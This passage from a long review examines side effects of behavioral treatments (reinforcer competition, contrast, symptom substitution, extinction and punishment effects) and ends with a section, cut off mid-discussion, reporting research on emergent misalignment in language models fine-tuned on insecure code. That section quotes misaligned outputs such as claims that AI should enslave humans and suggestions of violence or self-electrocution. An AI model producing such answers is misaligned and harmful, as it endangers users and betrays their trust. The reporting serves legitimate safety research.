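Shouting might earn attention, wandering might earn a break from work, and the new request might earn a snack, but the table adds these reinforcers up as if they were all the same kind of thing. *The Substitutability of Reinforcers* (1993) describes substitutability as a continuum. At one end are reinforcers that can replace each other, as two brands of juice might. In the middle are independent reinforcers, where having more of one doesn't affect how much of the other a person takes. At the other end are complements, such as salty snacks and drinks, where having more of one makes the other more attractive.

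Each kind leads to a different prediction. If the new request gets the boy the same attention as wandering does, he should wander less. If it gets him something unrelated, making the request may still take up some of his time, but he will want the teacher's attention as much as ever. And if it gets him 60 salty crackers an hour while wandering gets him to the water fountain, he may wander more, even though by the simple calculation his wandering would fall to one ninth.

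Shull and Fuqua (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *The collateral effects of behavioral interventions*, which reviews an issue of the field's main laboratory journal for readers who work on practical problems. They thought several of the issue's papers together suggested that interventions produce collateral effects, but that interactions among types of reinforcer will make these effects hard to predict in applied work. Clinicians therefore have reason to expect side effects, but not to rely on a formula to predict which ones. *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm*, which analyzes behavior as activities that share a fixed amount of time, also points to the need to monitor a client's alternative activities.

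A functional analysis can supply some of the information the formula lacks. If it shows that shouting and wandering both earn attention, for example, it is reasonable to count their reinforcers together. But it cannot show how many breaks are as reinforcing as one conversation.

### The same behavior in another situation

In behavioral contrast, responding in one situation changes in the opposite direction to reinforcement in another. The situations alternate, whereas Herrnstein's pigeons had both disks in front of them at once. Reynolds introduced the term in 1961. His pigeons pecked a key lit in one color and then another, and at first pecking earned food equally often under both. When he stopped the food under one color, the birds pecked less under that color and faster under the other, even though they earned no more food there than before.

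This increase is called positive contrast. In negative contrast, responding falls in the unchanged situation because the other now provides more reinforcement. In *A Theory of Behavioral Contrast*, Killeen (2014) describes a pigeon that can earn food about every three minutes under either of two colors. If food starts to come about every minute under one color, the bird will typically peck more slowly under the other.

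Contrast is not response generalization, because the bird makes the same response, a peck, under both colors. It is closer to stimulus generalization but works in the opposite direction. If a school stops rewarding a girl's complaints, she should also complain less at home if the effect is stimulus generalization, but more if it is contrast. Contrast researchers call a change in the same direction "induction," a confusing term because Skinner used it for spread among similar responses.

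Herrnstein extended his equations to contrast by counting part of the reinforcement available in the other situation. For the girl's complaints at home, the formula would be

share at home = *r*(home) / [*r*(home) + *m* × *r*(school) + *r*(other activities at home)],

where *m* measures how strongly one situation affects the other. Suppose complaints earn 20 reinforcers an hour at home and 30 at school, other activities at home earn 20, and *m* is one third. Complaints should then make up 20/50, or 40 percent, of her behavior at home. After the school stops rewarding them, the figure is 20/40, or 50 percent. If *m* is zero, it is 50 percent all along and nothing changes.

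Nobody has a good estimate of *m* for a home and a school. In the laboratory, the situations typically alternate every few minutes. Epstein (1985), in *The Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, objected to applying the matching law across settings.

Contrast occurs in children, at least in the laboratory. Waite and Osborne (1972), in *Sustained behavioral contrast in children*, first rewarded responses at irregular intervals in two alternating situations, and the children responded equally fast in both. When rewards stopped in one situation, the rates separated, and the children responded faster where rewards continued. The word "sustained" matters because Nevin and Shettleworth (1966), in *An analysis of contrast effects in multiple schedules*, had distinguished lasting contrast from a brief change within each period, and a brief change would matter little to a parent.

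Zukerman (1974) got a different result with everyday behavior in *Effects of a Multiple Schedule on Interactions of Multiple Responses with Children*. He rewarded a group of children at irregular intervals when all of them were in their seats and attending to their work, during two alternating periods signaled by lights. He then stopped the rewards in one period and kept them in the other. Contrast would have meant more sitting and attending in the period that was still rewarded, but he did not find this increase. Leaving seats, aggression or complaining, and off-task talking increased in both periods. These behaviors evidently spread from the unrewarded period into the rewarded one, which contrast researchers call induction.

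Part of the pigeons' contrast may also be specific to pecking. A lit key that signals food attracts pecks by itself, so some of the extra pecks may be aimed at the signal. *Behavioral Contrast In The Pigeon* reports an experiment in which the colored signals were moved to a second key. The birds pecked that key often during the periods when food was available, and contrast on the food-producing key disappeared. Children don't hit a light because it signals food, so evidence from children is more useful here than more evidence from pigeons. The two studies of children disagree.

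### How contrast might work

According to Killeen, laboratory work soon established that contrast depends on how often the animal is reinforced in the other situation, not on how much it responds there. By loose analogy, the preschool boy's disruptions would have come from the loss of his teacher's attention, not from the decline in his talk.

Killeen explains contrast by competition between behaviors within each situation. Food strengthens pecking and whatever else the bird was doing shortly before the food came, such as preening or walking around. When the key changes color, pecking adjusts quickly because the bird is looking at the key, while the other behaviors adjust more slowly. After a period with little food, the bird carries over little of this competing behavior, so it pecks faster than usual for a while.

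In a slightly simplified form, his equation for the rate of the target response is

*B* = *k* × *A*(target) / [1 + *A*(target)] × 1 / [1 + *A*(competing)],

where *k* is the highest possible rate and each *A* is the strength of a kind of behavior. If both strengths are 1, the bird pecks at a quarter of its highest rate. If the competing strength falls to 0.5, it pecks at a third of its highest rate. Pecking has become a third faster with no change in its own strength.

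Killeen fitted the model to data from two of Nevin and Shettleworth's pigeons. The birds worked in alternating three-minute periods, with food available about every two minutes in one and every six in the other. The competing behavior adjusted with an average time constant of 22 seconds, the time it took to move about 63 percent of the way to its new level. This sort of contrast is strongest just after the change and often fades with training, so it does not explain sustained contrast. Killeen attributes a later-developing form, which is strongest toward the end of a period, to the period that comes next.

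Hinson and Staddon had proposed an earlier version of this idea, in which an animal does its other activities while pecking isn't rewarded and so has less need for them when pecking is rewarded. Killeen objects that when an experimenter signaled each available feeding in the other situation, the birds had plenty of time for other activities, yet contrast did not change.

If a child's behavior is worst in the first minutes of a lesson, something may be carrying over from the previous activity. If it gets worse toward the end, what comes next is a more likely cause.

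### Behaviors that interfere with each other

Some behaviors, such as sitting still and walking around the room, cannot occur together. Others are functionally incompatible, which means that a person could physically do both at once but they serve opposing purposes. Someone who rocks back and forth to get out of a chore could rock while doing it, but doing the chore means the rocking has failed.

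Mace and Belfiore (1990) treated stereotypy that got a person out of tasks. They made several easy requests that the person usually followed, then one that the person usually refused. Compliance increased and stereotypy decreased. Functional incompatibility would explain this, because a person who complies is no longer trying to escape. But the run of easy successes might also have made the next request less unpleasant, leaving less reason to escape. In that case, the improved situation changed both compliance and stereotypy, and neither had to affect the other.

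If functional incompatibility is the right explanation, compliance should reduce stereotypy that serves as an escape much more than stereotypy that a person does for the sensation. Someone who hums because he likes the sound can go on humming while he puts the blocks away. Either kind of incompatibility should also work in both directions, as it did when Parrish and colleagues treated compliance and inappropriate behavior in turn.

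Zukerman used classroom records to calculate how likely one behavior was given that another was occurring. The undesirable behaviors were generally unlikely, and sometimes impossible, while a child was seated and attending, which fits interference between good and bad behavior. Stereotyped behavior was mostly independent of the rest. The other undesirable behaviors, however, were generally more likely when one of them was occurring. Competition for time alone would not explain this, because more wandering would leave less time for chatting and complaining. Leaving his seat also brings a child closer to people he can talk to.

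### Changes in what surrounds the child

The preschool study suggested that treating one behavior can change the consequences of others. Treatment can also lead to new activities. If a boy stops hitting, other boys may invite him to play football, and he may then run more, talk more and learn to swear.

If this explanation is right, other people should start to treat the boy differently before his untreated behavior changes. The explanation is probably wrong if the untreated behavior changes within minutes, before anyone has had a chance to respond differently. It is also doubtful if the behavior changes just as much when adults follow a script that holds their responses constant. Wahler's rather coarse records of social events did not support it.

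The treatment can also affect an untreated behavior by accident. *Collateral effects of response blocking during the treatment of stereotypic behavior* (Lerman, Kelley and colleagues, 2003) describes a woman with autism who repeatedly tapped her head and teeth. When the researchers blocked the tapping, she wrung her hands more and used leisure items less. Competition could explain the hand-wringing, but it predicts more leisure activity, because she had more time for it, so the two changes probably had different causes. The results suggested that blocking had accidentally punished her for handling the items. This could happen if she often tapped while holding something, so that the interruption followed both.

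### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ most clearly when a therapist reduces a behavior by extinction and provides no alternative.

| Explanation | Expected change in untreated behavior | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar form | Similar behaviors decrease too | Unlike forms decrease just as much |
| The shared consequence becomes less valuable | The whole functional class decreases | Only one member of the class decreases |
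| Competition for reinforcement | Other behaviors increase, in proportion to what they earn | One increases alone, although the others still earn as much |
| Behavioral contrast | The same behavior increases in another situation | It stays the same or decreases there |
| Incompatibility | The competing behavior increases | The two often occur together |
| Changed surroundings | Either direction, after a delay | The change comes before anyone responds differently |

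The direction of change often can't distinguish between these explanations. If shouting and wandering both decrease, the teacher may have made attention less valuable by giving plenty of it, or she may have taught a request that is reinforced more than either behavior. The matching law predicts that extinction alone will decrease the treated behavior and increase the untreated one, but that both will decrease if the alternative is reinforced richly enough.

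An experiment with the boy who shouts and wanders could distinguish between several of the explanations. In the first phase, the teacher ignores his shouting. In the second, she still ignores it but gives him 30 moments of attention an hour on a timer, as many as his shouting usually gets. In the third, she gives him 60. She returns to her usual responses between phases, and an observer records everything. If the behaviors compete for reinforcement, wandering should rise to one third of his time in the first phase, stay at its usual one sixth in the second and fall to one ninth in the third. If wandering increases only because it is incompatible with shouting, it should increase in all three phases, as long as shouting stays low.

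The observer could also record loud singing that makes his classmates laugh. Singing resembles shouting but has a different consequence, so a decrease in singing would suggest that similarity of form explains the change. Recording his shouting in the next lesson, where another teacher still responds to it, would test for contrast. Recording how his classmates treat him would show whether their behavior changed before his did.

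If the timer goes off while the boy is wandering, the teacher should delay her visit until he has been back in his seat for a few seconds. Otherwise she may accidentally reinforce the wandering, and an increase in wandering in the second phase would look like evidence of incompatibility.

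## Symptom substitution and the side effects of treatment

Long before behavior analysts began to record new problems caused by treatment, psychoanalysts predicted that a patient who lost one symptom through direct treatment would develop another in its place. This prediction, called symptom substitution, became a standard objection to behavior therapy, a family of treatments that work directly on people's fears and habits. Psyciencia's *¿Qué sucede cuando un síntoma deja de estar presente* points out that if the objection is right, such treatments offer only temporary relief.

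### The psychodynamic argument

Psychodynamic therapy descends from Freud's psychoanalysis and looks for unconscious conflicts behind a patient's difficulties. Its case for symptom substitution has three premises:

1. A symptom expresses an underlying cause, usually an unconscious conflict.
2. A treatment aimed only at the symptom leaves that cause in place.
3. A cause that remains active will produce another symptom when it can no longer produce the first.

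The conclusion is that the patient will develop a new symptom, possibly a worse one.

The last premise needs more support than it usually gets, because a conflict that survives treatment might persist without causing any symptom. According to Mind Hacks' *Whatever happened to symptom substitution?* (2008), Freud took inspiration from the first law of thermodynamics, which holds that energy changes form but never disappears. If a conflict generates mental energy and a symptom releases it, then removing the symptom should lead to another one. But nobody has measured this energy, so there is no reason to think it is conserved. Without support from physics, the premise is a guess about how conflicts behave, and it may be true of some and false of others.

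Therapists who accept the argument can point to cases in which a patient's past seems to explain a symptom. The psychiatrist Eric Plakun told The Carlat Report about a woman who developed a phobia of bridges after her father died. Many years earlier, she had been terrified while coming down a fire tower, and her father had refused to hold her hand, gone down alone and made fun of her from the bottom. Plakun thought his death felt like a second abandonment and revived her old fear of falling. On this reading, a therapist who walked her across bridges until she felt calm would have left the abandonment unaddressed, and it might then have troubled her in some other way.

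Psychiatric News gives a similar account of panic attacks. Some patients are angry with a person they depend on and fear that their anger will destroy the relationship. A panic attack turns their attention to their bodies and makes them look ill instead of angry. In this account the symptom serves a purpose for the patient, which is a better reason than the energy theory gives to expect a replacement symptom. A behavior analyst could accept part of this account, since looking ill changes how other people respond.

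There is also evidence that psychodynamic therapy helps people. Shedler (2010), in *The Efficacy of Psychodynamic Psychotherapy*, argues that its effects are as large as those of treatments promoted as "evidence based", and that patients seem to go on improving after it ends. Psychiatric News' *Psychodynamic Psychotherapy Today* describes a 2015 review of 64 randomized trials, in which the benefits were stable or had grown by follow-up. One would expect continued improvement if the therapy had dealt with a cause. But these results are little evidence of symptom substitution. Better evidence would be a finding that patients whose therapists treated only the symptom developed new problems more often than other patients did.

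### Objections to the premises

The psychologist Albert Bandura challenged the argument's starting point in *Principles of Behavior Modification* (1969), where he argued that calling a behavior a symptom is largely a social judgment. A civilian who commits a brutal killing and a soldier who cannot bring himself to kill may both receive a psychiatric diagnosis. Some parents praise the same aggression that a school treats as a sign of a disordered personality. The behavior may still have a hidden cause, but labeling it a symptom is not evidence of one.

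His best example comes from Ayllon, Haughton and Hughes, who in 1965 got a woman with schizophrenia to carry a broom around by occasionally rewarding her for it. A psychotherapist who did not know about the rewards suggested that the broom might be a child, a phallic symbol or the scepter of an omnipotent queen. She soon stopped carrying it after the rewards ended, and had not resumed at a two-year follow-up.

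A therapist can evidently find a deep meaning in a habit that has none. However, the experimenters had created this habit, unlike the bridge phobia. Bandura also reports only that the broom-carrying did not return, so the woman may have taken up some other odd habit.

Bandura also argues that direct treatment does address the cause of a behavior. Short of damaging the nervous system, he says, a therapist can change a behavior only by changing the conditions that control it. All effective therapists therefore treat causes, but they disagree about what the causes are. He describes a withdrawn boy who spent about 80 percent of his time at nursery school alone. His teachers comforted him when he was by himself, talked to him about his loneliness and took little notice when he joined other children. When they gave him attention only for joining in, he was soon playing with others about 60 percent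 of the time. When they went back to comforting him, he withdrew again. A therapist who saw his isolation as a symptom of loneliness would probably have recommended comforting him, which would have maintained the isolation.

The hardest problem is saying in advance what counts as a substitute. Bandura complains that the hypothesis doesn't define a symptom or specify when, in what circumstances or in what form a new one should appear. Suppose the woman with the bridge phobia recovers in the spring and is drinking heavily by the fall. The drinking may be a new outlet for her old conflict. But she may be drinking because she lost her job in August, or she may always have drunk too much and nobody noticed while they were focused on the phobia. Bandura lists these three possibilities and says there are no reliable criteria for choosing between them.

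His objection also counts against confident denials of symptom substitution, since no one can rule out substitute symptoms without being able to say what they would look like. In 1958 one critic, Yates, claimed that symptom substitution did not occur, whereas in 1962 Bookbinder warned that substitute symptoms might endanger patients' lives.

### Substitution, generalization and covariation

Kazdin reviewed the problem in 1982 in *Symptom substitution, generalization, and response covariation*. The three ideas in the title are easy to confuse because each concerns a change in something the therapist did not treat.

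Symptom substitution is a stronger claim than generalization or covariation. It requires that the new behavior be a problem, that it appear because the old one went away, and that the same untreated cause produced both. Generalization means that the benefit of treatment spreads to other behavior, while covariation means only that behaviors change together, for whatever reason. If a boy stops wetting the bed and starts having tantrums, that is covariation. To call it substitution, a therapist also needs evidence that one conflict caused both problems. If he stops wetting the bed and his tantrums decrease, that is also covariation and may be generalization, but the psychodynamic argument predicts the opposite.

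Separating "symptom substitution" from "side effects" lets researchers record new problems without first deciding whether Freud was right. It also means that a new problem after treatment is not, by itself, evidence for the psychodynamic theory.

Peterson, McGuire and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Examination of Symptom Substitution Associated With Behavior Therapy*, draw on Kazdin and a later review by Tryon to set out what a test of symptom substitution requires. The researcher has to list the patient's symptoms before treatment to be able to tell which ones are new. New symptoms have to appear within a stated period, and there have to be more of them than the disorder's ordinary fluctuations would produce.

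According to Peterson and colleagues, Kazdin thought it important to continue monitoring after treatment ends, while Tryon's approach concentrates on the treatment period. Longer monitoring would catch substitute symptoms that develop slowly, but it would also pick up more coincidental events, such as job losses and illnesses. A comparison group largely solves this problem, since such events should be about as common in both groups.

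### What the outcome studies found

In *Whatever happened to symptom substitution?*, Tryon (2008) says that researchers abandoned the question of whether symptom substitution occurs without answering it, partly because it did not seem to occur and partly because they thought it too difficult to study. He argues that the idea can be tested and that it still matters, because many programs teach the psychodynamic model and many clinicians use it. According to Mind Hacks, he concludes that there is "virtually no evidence" for the idea and that it should therefore be dropped.

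A lack of evidence for symptom substitution means less when few people have looked for it. Tryon also proposes a way to certify that a symptom is a genuine psychoanalytic one. Without such a check, a defender of the theory can dismiss any negative result by saying that the symptom did not come from a conflict.

Tics are sudden movements or sounds, such as blinking, jerking the head or clearing the throat. They are convenient for testing symptom substitution because observers can see or hear them, and people with Tourette's disorder have several kinds. In 2003 Woods and colleagues treated only the vocal tics of five children. According to Peterson and colleagues, the treated tics fell by 83 percent, the untreated motor tics fell by 26 percent, and nobody reported new ones. This looks more like generalization than substitution, but with five children and tics that come and go, the 26 percent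 drop could be due to chance.

Peterson and colleagues then combined two randomized trials with usable records for 134 children and 94 adults. Over ten weeks, participants had eight sessions of either behavior therapy or supportive therapy. In behavior therapy they learned, among other things, to make a competing response when a tic was coming, such as tensing the muscles that oppose the movement. In supportive therapy they learned about tics and talked about living with them but got no advice on controlling them. If tics release inner pressure, tensing the opposing muscles should block that release about as directly as any treatment could.

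Evaluators who did not know which therapy each person received went through a checklist of 40 common tics at the start, then asked about new bothersome tics halfway through and at the end. The researchers counted a tic as new only if it was not on the person's earlier lists. New tics appeared in 62 percent of people in behavior therapy and 55 percent of those in supportive therapy, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .35).

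Almost two thirds of the patients in the first group developed new tics during treatment, but the comparison group shows that new tics are common in this disorder whether or not anyone treats the old ones. A therapist who saw only the first group might well have mistaken the new tics for symptom substitution.

Still, a nonsignificant difference does not prove that the groups were the same. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 percentage points fewer new-tic cases with behavior therapy to about 19 points more. That is wide enough to include a good deal of substitution. About 45 percent of people responded well to behavior therapy and 13 percent to supportive therapy. Suppose every one of them paid for the improvement with a new tic, and everybody else developed new tics at some common background rate, *b*. For the supportive group,

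0.13 + 0.87*b* = 0.55, so *b* is about 0.49.

For the behavior therapy group, the predicted figure is then

0.45 + (0.55 × 0.49) = 0.72.

The trials found 62 percent, not 72, but the interval includes the predicted gap of about 16 points between the groups. The group comparison is therefore some evidence against even this extreme form of substitution, but it does not rule it out.

A comparison within the behavior therapy group is more informative. If losing a tic leads to a new one, people whose treated tics shrank or disappeared should have had more new tics than people whose tics stayed the same. Peterson and colleagues found no such association. People in behavior therapy also didn't have more adverse events or need more tic medication than people in supportive therapy. Their other psychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and depression, didn't get worse relative to supportive therapy either,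 though those results were available only for the children.

Defenders of symptom substitution could still object that ten weeks may be too short for a substitute symptom to develop, or that tics may have a neurological origin, in which case they never expressed a conflict. A trial in bulimia, an eating disorder that psychoanalysts do treat, partly answers both objections. Peterson and colleagues report that it compared cognitive-behavioral therapy, which works on the patient's present habits and beliefs, with psychoanalytic therapy. After two years, the patients in cognitive-behavioral therapy had done better, with no sign of symptom substitution.

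Clinicians no longer have good reason to warn patients that direct treatment will probably give them a new symptom. But the evidence covers only a few disorders. Treatment can still lead to new problems, and behavior analysts have produced some themselves.

### When the old reason is still there

Bandura rejected the theory of symptom substitution but accepted that new problems sometimes follow treatment. In his account, a person whose usual way of coping stops working falls back on another, much as Sprague and Horner's pupils did when one of their problem behaviors was blocked. If nearly all of the person's other strategies are bad, the therapist may face many of them in turn.

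Miller demonstrated symptom substitution in a 1948 experiment in which he controlled the cause. Rats received shocks in a white compartment and learned to escape through an open door into a black one. They kept running after the shocks stopped because the white compartment still frightened them. Miller then closed the door so that it opened only when a rat turned a wheel, and the rats learned to turn it. When he changed the door to open with a bar instead, they soon stopped turning the wheel and pressed the bar.

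Miller's result fits the psychodynamic argument surprisingly well. The running expressed an underlying fear, blocking it left the fear in place, and the fear produced new behavior. But Miller knew where the fear came from, and he had to supply a working wheel or bar. Fear alone did not determine what the rats would do next, and a rat with no way out could only have frozen or scrambled at the walls. Leaving the rat in the white compartment without shocks until it was no longer afraid could also remove the fear directly. Exposure treatment for a phobia works in much the same way, so if it succeeds, it removes the fear that would have driven a replacement symptom.

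The two theories make different predictions about a girl who screams because screaming brings her mother. If her mother ignores the screams but answers promptly when the girl calls her by name, a behavior analyst expects no new problem. Under the other theory, the girl's conflict about her mother would be as strong as ever and should produce a new symptom. If her mother offers no alternative to screaming, both theories allow for a new problem, but only the behavior analyst can predict that it would be something that brings her mother, such as hitting the baby.

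Like therapists who combine extinction with teaching a request, Bandura recommended building up a good alternative behavior while removing the reward for the problem behavior. He warned that extinction, punishment and physical restraint are risky when therapists use them alone, though the risks differ.

### Extinction: bursts and aggression

When a behavior no longer gets its usual result, people often do more of it before they do less. A man whose elevator does not come presses the button several times, and a child whose mother ignores her whining may whine louder. Behavior analysts call this an extinction burst. It can be the most alarming part of treatment, but it is not a collateral change, because the behavior that increases is the one the therapist is treating.

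Extinction bursts are less common than their reputation suggests. In *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995), Lerman and Iwata examined 113 data sets from applied research and found an initial increase in the behavior in 24 percent, including 36 percent of cases where extinction was the only treatment and 12 percent where therapists combined it with something else. The cases weren't randomly assigned to treatments, so the combined treatments may have gone to different people or problems. Still, a threefold difference is large, and a child with another way to get her mother's attention would plausibly whine less.

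An adult who gives in to an extinction burst can do lasting damage because, as Bandura notes, any reward during extinction can bring a behavior back at a higher level than before.

Aggression during extinction is a collateral change when the therapist is treating a different behavior. In 1999, Lerman, Iwata and Wallace examined extinction bursts and aggression in people receiving treatment for self-injury. They found one or the other in many cases, and less of both when therapists combined extinction with other procedures. Counting the two separately matters because a chart of self-injury alone could show a smooth decline while the person was hitting staff.

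Hitting that appears after self-injury stops being rewarded has two possible explanations. It may bring the same reward that self-injury did, which would put it in the same functional class, or the loss of an expected reward may provoke it directly. Epstein lists emotional behavior among the usual effects of withholding reinforcement, along with more forceful and more variable responding. If the hitting is rewarded by attention, it should become rare when staff protect themselves without giving any. If the loss provokes it, it should be most frequent just after the reward stops, and it may be directed at furniture as readily as at people. A therapist who mistakes provoked aggression for attention-seeking will withhold still more reward and may make things worse.

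Extinction also makes behavior more variable, so it can lead people to try new behaviors as well as return to old habits. A child may try things she has never done before, such as making a polite request, and adults' reactions determine which of them she keeps. In 1996, Lerman and Iwata reviewed the direct and indirect effects of extinction and concluded that researchers did not yet know enough to give clinicians a full set of rules for using it.

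### Punishment: what reviews report

In the 1950s, Skinner warned about the side effects of punishment. As Epstein recounts, he thought it made people want to attack whoever punished them, that it could cause disabling emotional reactions, and that a conflict between the punished act and the effort to avoid it could lead to problems such as stuttering. Later writers added that punishment might suppress a wide range of other behavior, make people avoid the punisher, leave them rigid and ritualistic, and teach them by example to punish others.

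Much of this list came from laboratory work with animals or from general reasoning. But reviews of punishment in treatment, including Matson and Taras's in 1989 and Lerman and Vorndran's in 2002, describe both harmful and beneficial side effects. Some people became aggressive, cried or tried to get away. Others became more sociable, paid more attention or played more once they had stopped hurting themselves. These improvements are understandable, since someone who is no longer hitting his head has both hands free, and people are more willing to sit beside him.

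The frequency of each kind of change is much less certain. Researchers chose which side effects to look for, and many recorded only those they happened to notice. A therapist who has just used an unpleasant procedure also has a reason to notice benefits, such as the patient smiling more. Better estimates would require trials that record the same list of behaviors in every participant, but ethical limits on punishment make such trials unlikely.

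Punished behavior can return when the punisher is away, because people learn who punishes and when. This explanation doesn't require supposing that punishment harms the personality. Bandura quotes a description of an autistic boy called Billy, whose father punished him quickly for misbehaving. Billy behaved perfectly while his father was home, so his father could honestly have reported that punishment worked. When his father left, Billy watched from the window until the car had pulled out, then tore up his mother's evening dresses, smashed furniture and bit the walls.

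Punishment can also change which offense a person commits. Bandura argues that an offender who has few honest ways of getting what he wants will probably replace a punished offense with one that is harder to detect. If a school punishes shouting, students may whisper threats instead. These are worse for the victim, but teachers miss them more easily, so the school's records would show an improvement.

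### Does reward have side effects too?

Balsam and Bondy (1983), in *The negative side effects of reward*, thought that the field had worried about the side effects of punishment but too little about those of reward. Basic research had found that reward and punishment affect behavior in symmetrical ways, so they argued that reward should have negative side effects parallel to those of punishment.

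Epstein's reply restates several of Balsam and Bondy's examples. If a teacher has a limited supply of tokens, a pupil gains by stopping his classmates from earning any, and may do it by getting them into trouble. Rats that receive food at fixed intervals drink far too much water while they wait. A very rewarding therapy session might leave a patient listless and depressed for the rest of the week. Balsam and Bondy also describe a Dr. B., who praised a quiet student's comments until the student would not stop talking.

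Epstein thought their reasoning supported the opposite conclusion, that reward should have good side effects. If reward and punishment have opposite effects, and punishment causes unpleasant emotions, then reward should cause pleasant ones. Likewise, if punishment makes people flee or attack, reward should make them approach and show affection.

He is right that the symmetry does not prove the conclusion, but his own version does not prove the opposite, because two effects can be opposite in direction and both unwelcome. If punishment makes a child avoid her teacher, reward may make her follow the teacher around all day, which would keep her from making friends. Affection can also be a nuisance, as can an increase in general activity during a spelling test. Symmetry is a reason to look for side effects of reward, but we have to observe them to know whether they are harmful.

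Epstein also objected that Balsam and Bondy had blamed reinforcement for the faults of particular arrangements. The pupil who gets his classmates into trouble is responding to a shortage of tokens, and a teacher with enough tokens for everyone would not have the problem. The rats drink during the periods when no food is available, so the lack of reinforcement may be responsible. Epstein doubted that one rewarding hour a week could have much effect on the depressed patient's other 167 hours. He thought Dr. B. had done his job badly, since he had taught the student to talk without teaching him when to stop.

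This advice is useful for anyone designing a reward program, because each diagnosis suggests a repair, but it is less convincing as a defense of reward. Teachers have to use a particular schedule and supply of rewards, and there are always times when no reward is coming. A defender of punishment could likewise blame Billy's trouble on a bad arrangement, since his mother did not punish him as his father did. If poor arrangements count against punishment, they should also count against reward.

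Epstein concedes that nobody can affect one response class without affecting others, and he would rather drop the phrase "side effects" and study everything that a treatment does. He therefore agrees with Balsam and Bondy that rewards change more than the behavior they target, but disagrees with them about whether to blame the reward.

Epstein's ethical argument for trying reward first does not depend on symmetry. People seek out reinforcers and avoid punishers, and punishment can cause pain and fear even when a therapist uses it correctly. He compared the therapist to a doctor who tries rest and a hot compress before surgery. He also worried that a title like *The negative side effects of reward* might lead readers to think that reward and punishment are equally risky. In a rejoinder the same year, Balsam and Bondy answered his objection to their reasoning and his concern about the title,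 and restated their basic argument. His criticism refutes the strict inference from symmetry, but their case for watching what reward does to untreated behavior still holds, as does his case for trying reward first.

A larger dispute concerns whether rewards make people lose interest in an activity. Cameron and Pierce concluded in 1994 that this harm was limited and easy to prevent, but Deci, Koestner and Ryan found in 1999 that it was pervasive. By 2001, more than 100 experiments had addressed the question. That year, Cameron, Banko and Pierce published *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, whose subtitle calls such effects a myth. Their analysis found harm mainly when people already liked the activity and expected a tangible reward that was only loosely tied to how well they did. It also found that rewards increased interest in dull activities.

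Two of these three analyses come from the same group, so they are not independent. The pattern in the third is still consistent with Epstein's view, since the damage depends on how someone arranges the reward. But the pattern concerns the rewarded activity itself, as when a girl who loves drawing stops once the prizes end, so it is evidence about reward but not about collateral change.

### Behavior that reinforcers elicit

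A better arrangement can prevent a side effect only if the arrangement maintains it. Some behavior that occurs around a reward seems to need no reward of its own. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event signals another. Pavlov's dogs, for example, began to salivate at a signal that meant food. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, argue that applied behavior analysts wrongly reduce this process to glands and reflexes. Whenever a therapist rewards a child, the room, the therapist and the tray of treats come to signal the reward, whatever the child is doing. Those signals can produce excitement, approach and handling that the therapist never intended to train.

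The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then gave pigeons grain, regardless of what the birds did. Within 160 trials, 68 of 70 birds pecked the key, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Accidental reinforcement could explain why a bird kept pecking, but not why it first pecked. Birds that got the light and the food unpaired, or in the reverse order, were slower to start pecking.

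Williams and Williams went further by lighting a key for six seconds and then giving grain only if the bird had not pecked it. All ten birds trained this way from the start began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds, which had previously earned food by pecking, pecked only slightly less when pecking began to cancel the food, and they continued for more than 1,000 trials. Reinforcement for pecking cannot explain this, because a peck always prevented food on that trial.

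These results weaken Epstein's defense of reward. He acknowledged that a reinforcer can elicit behavior and interfere with the response it is meant to strengthen, but called this "at best a complication". The birds' pecking did not come from a badly designed reward that an experimenter could fix, and the explicit penalty did not stop most of them. If a child snatches at a token tray because the tray signals candy, a rule that snatching earns nothing may not help much, but moving the tray out of sight might.

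How much of children's collateral behavior arises in this way is unknown. Lewon and Domjan rely heavily on animal experiments for the basic effect, and a child who understands the rule may stop when the pigeons did not. A therapist could check with a mild version of the pigeon test, in which each snatch at the tray postpones the next token by a few seconds. If the snatching soon stops, its consequences were controlling it. If the child keeps snatching and losing tokens, the sight of the tray is a more likely cause than the consequences of snatching.

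## Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning in language models

Unlike clinicians treating a child, researchers who fine-tune a language model can copy it, train each copy on different examples and ask all the copies the same questions. If only the copies trained on flawed examples get worse, the examples are very likely the cause. In 2025, Betley and colleagues used such comparisons and found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this collateral change emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer, such as advice to commit a crime, conflicts with human values.

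### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues first reported the experiment in February 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had safety training, on 6,000 examples of insecure code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). In each example, a user asked for ordinary programming help and the reply contained a security flaw the user had not requested. Such a flaw might let a stranger read every customer's password.

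As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, while the original rarely did, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a press summary of the journal version. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent for the original. When asked for its philosophical views, it answered that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions other answers that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

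A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions the researchers selected. Nadaf reports a rate of 6 percent on a set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how widely the change had spread, because the selected questions may be the ones that show it best. Even 6 percent would be a serious rate for a chatbot that millions of people use.

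GPT-4o was not the only model affected. Nature Asia also names Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud.

### The security-course control

Any fine-tuning might damage a model's earlier safety training, so Betley and colleagues also trained copies on other data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the two main controls. One copy was trained on secure code and did not become broadly misaligned. Another was trained on insecure code, but the user explained that the code was for teaching, such as a computer security course. That copy did not become broadly misaligned either, though Nadaf writes more cautiously that the effect "largely disappears."

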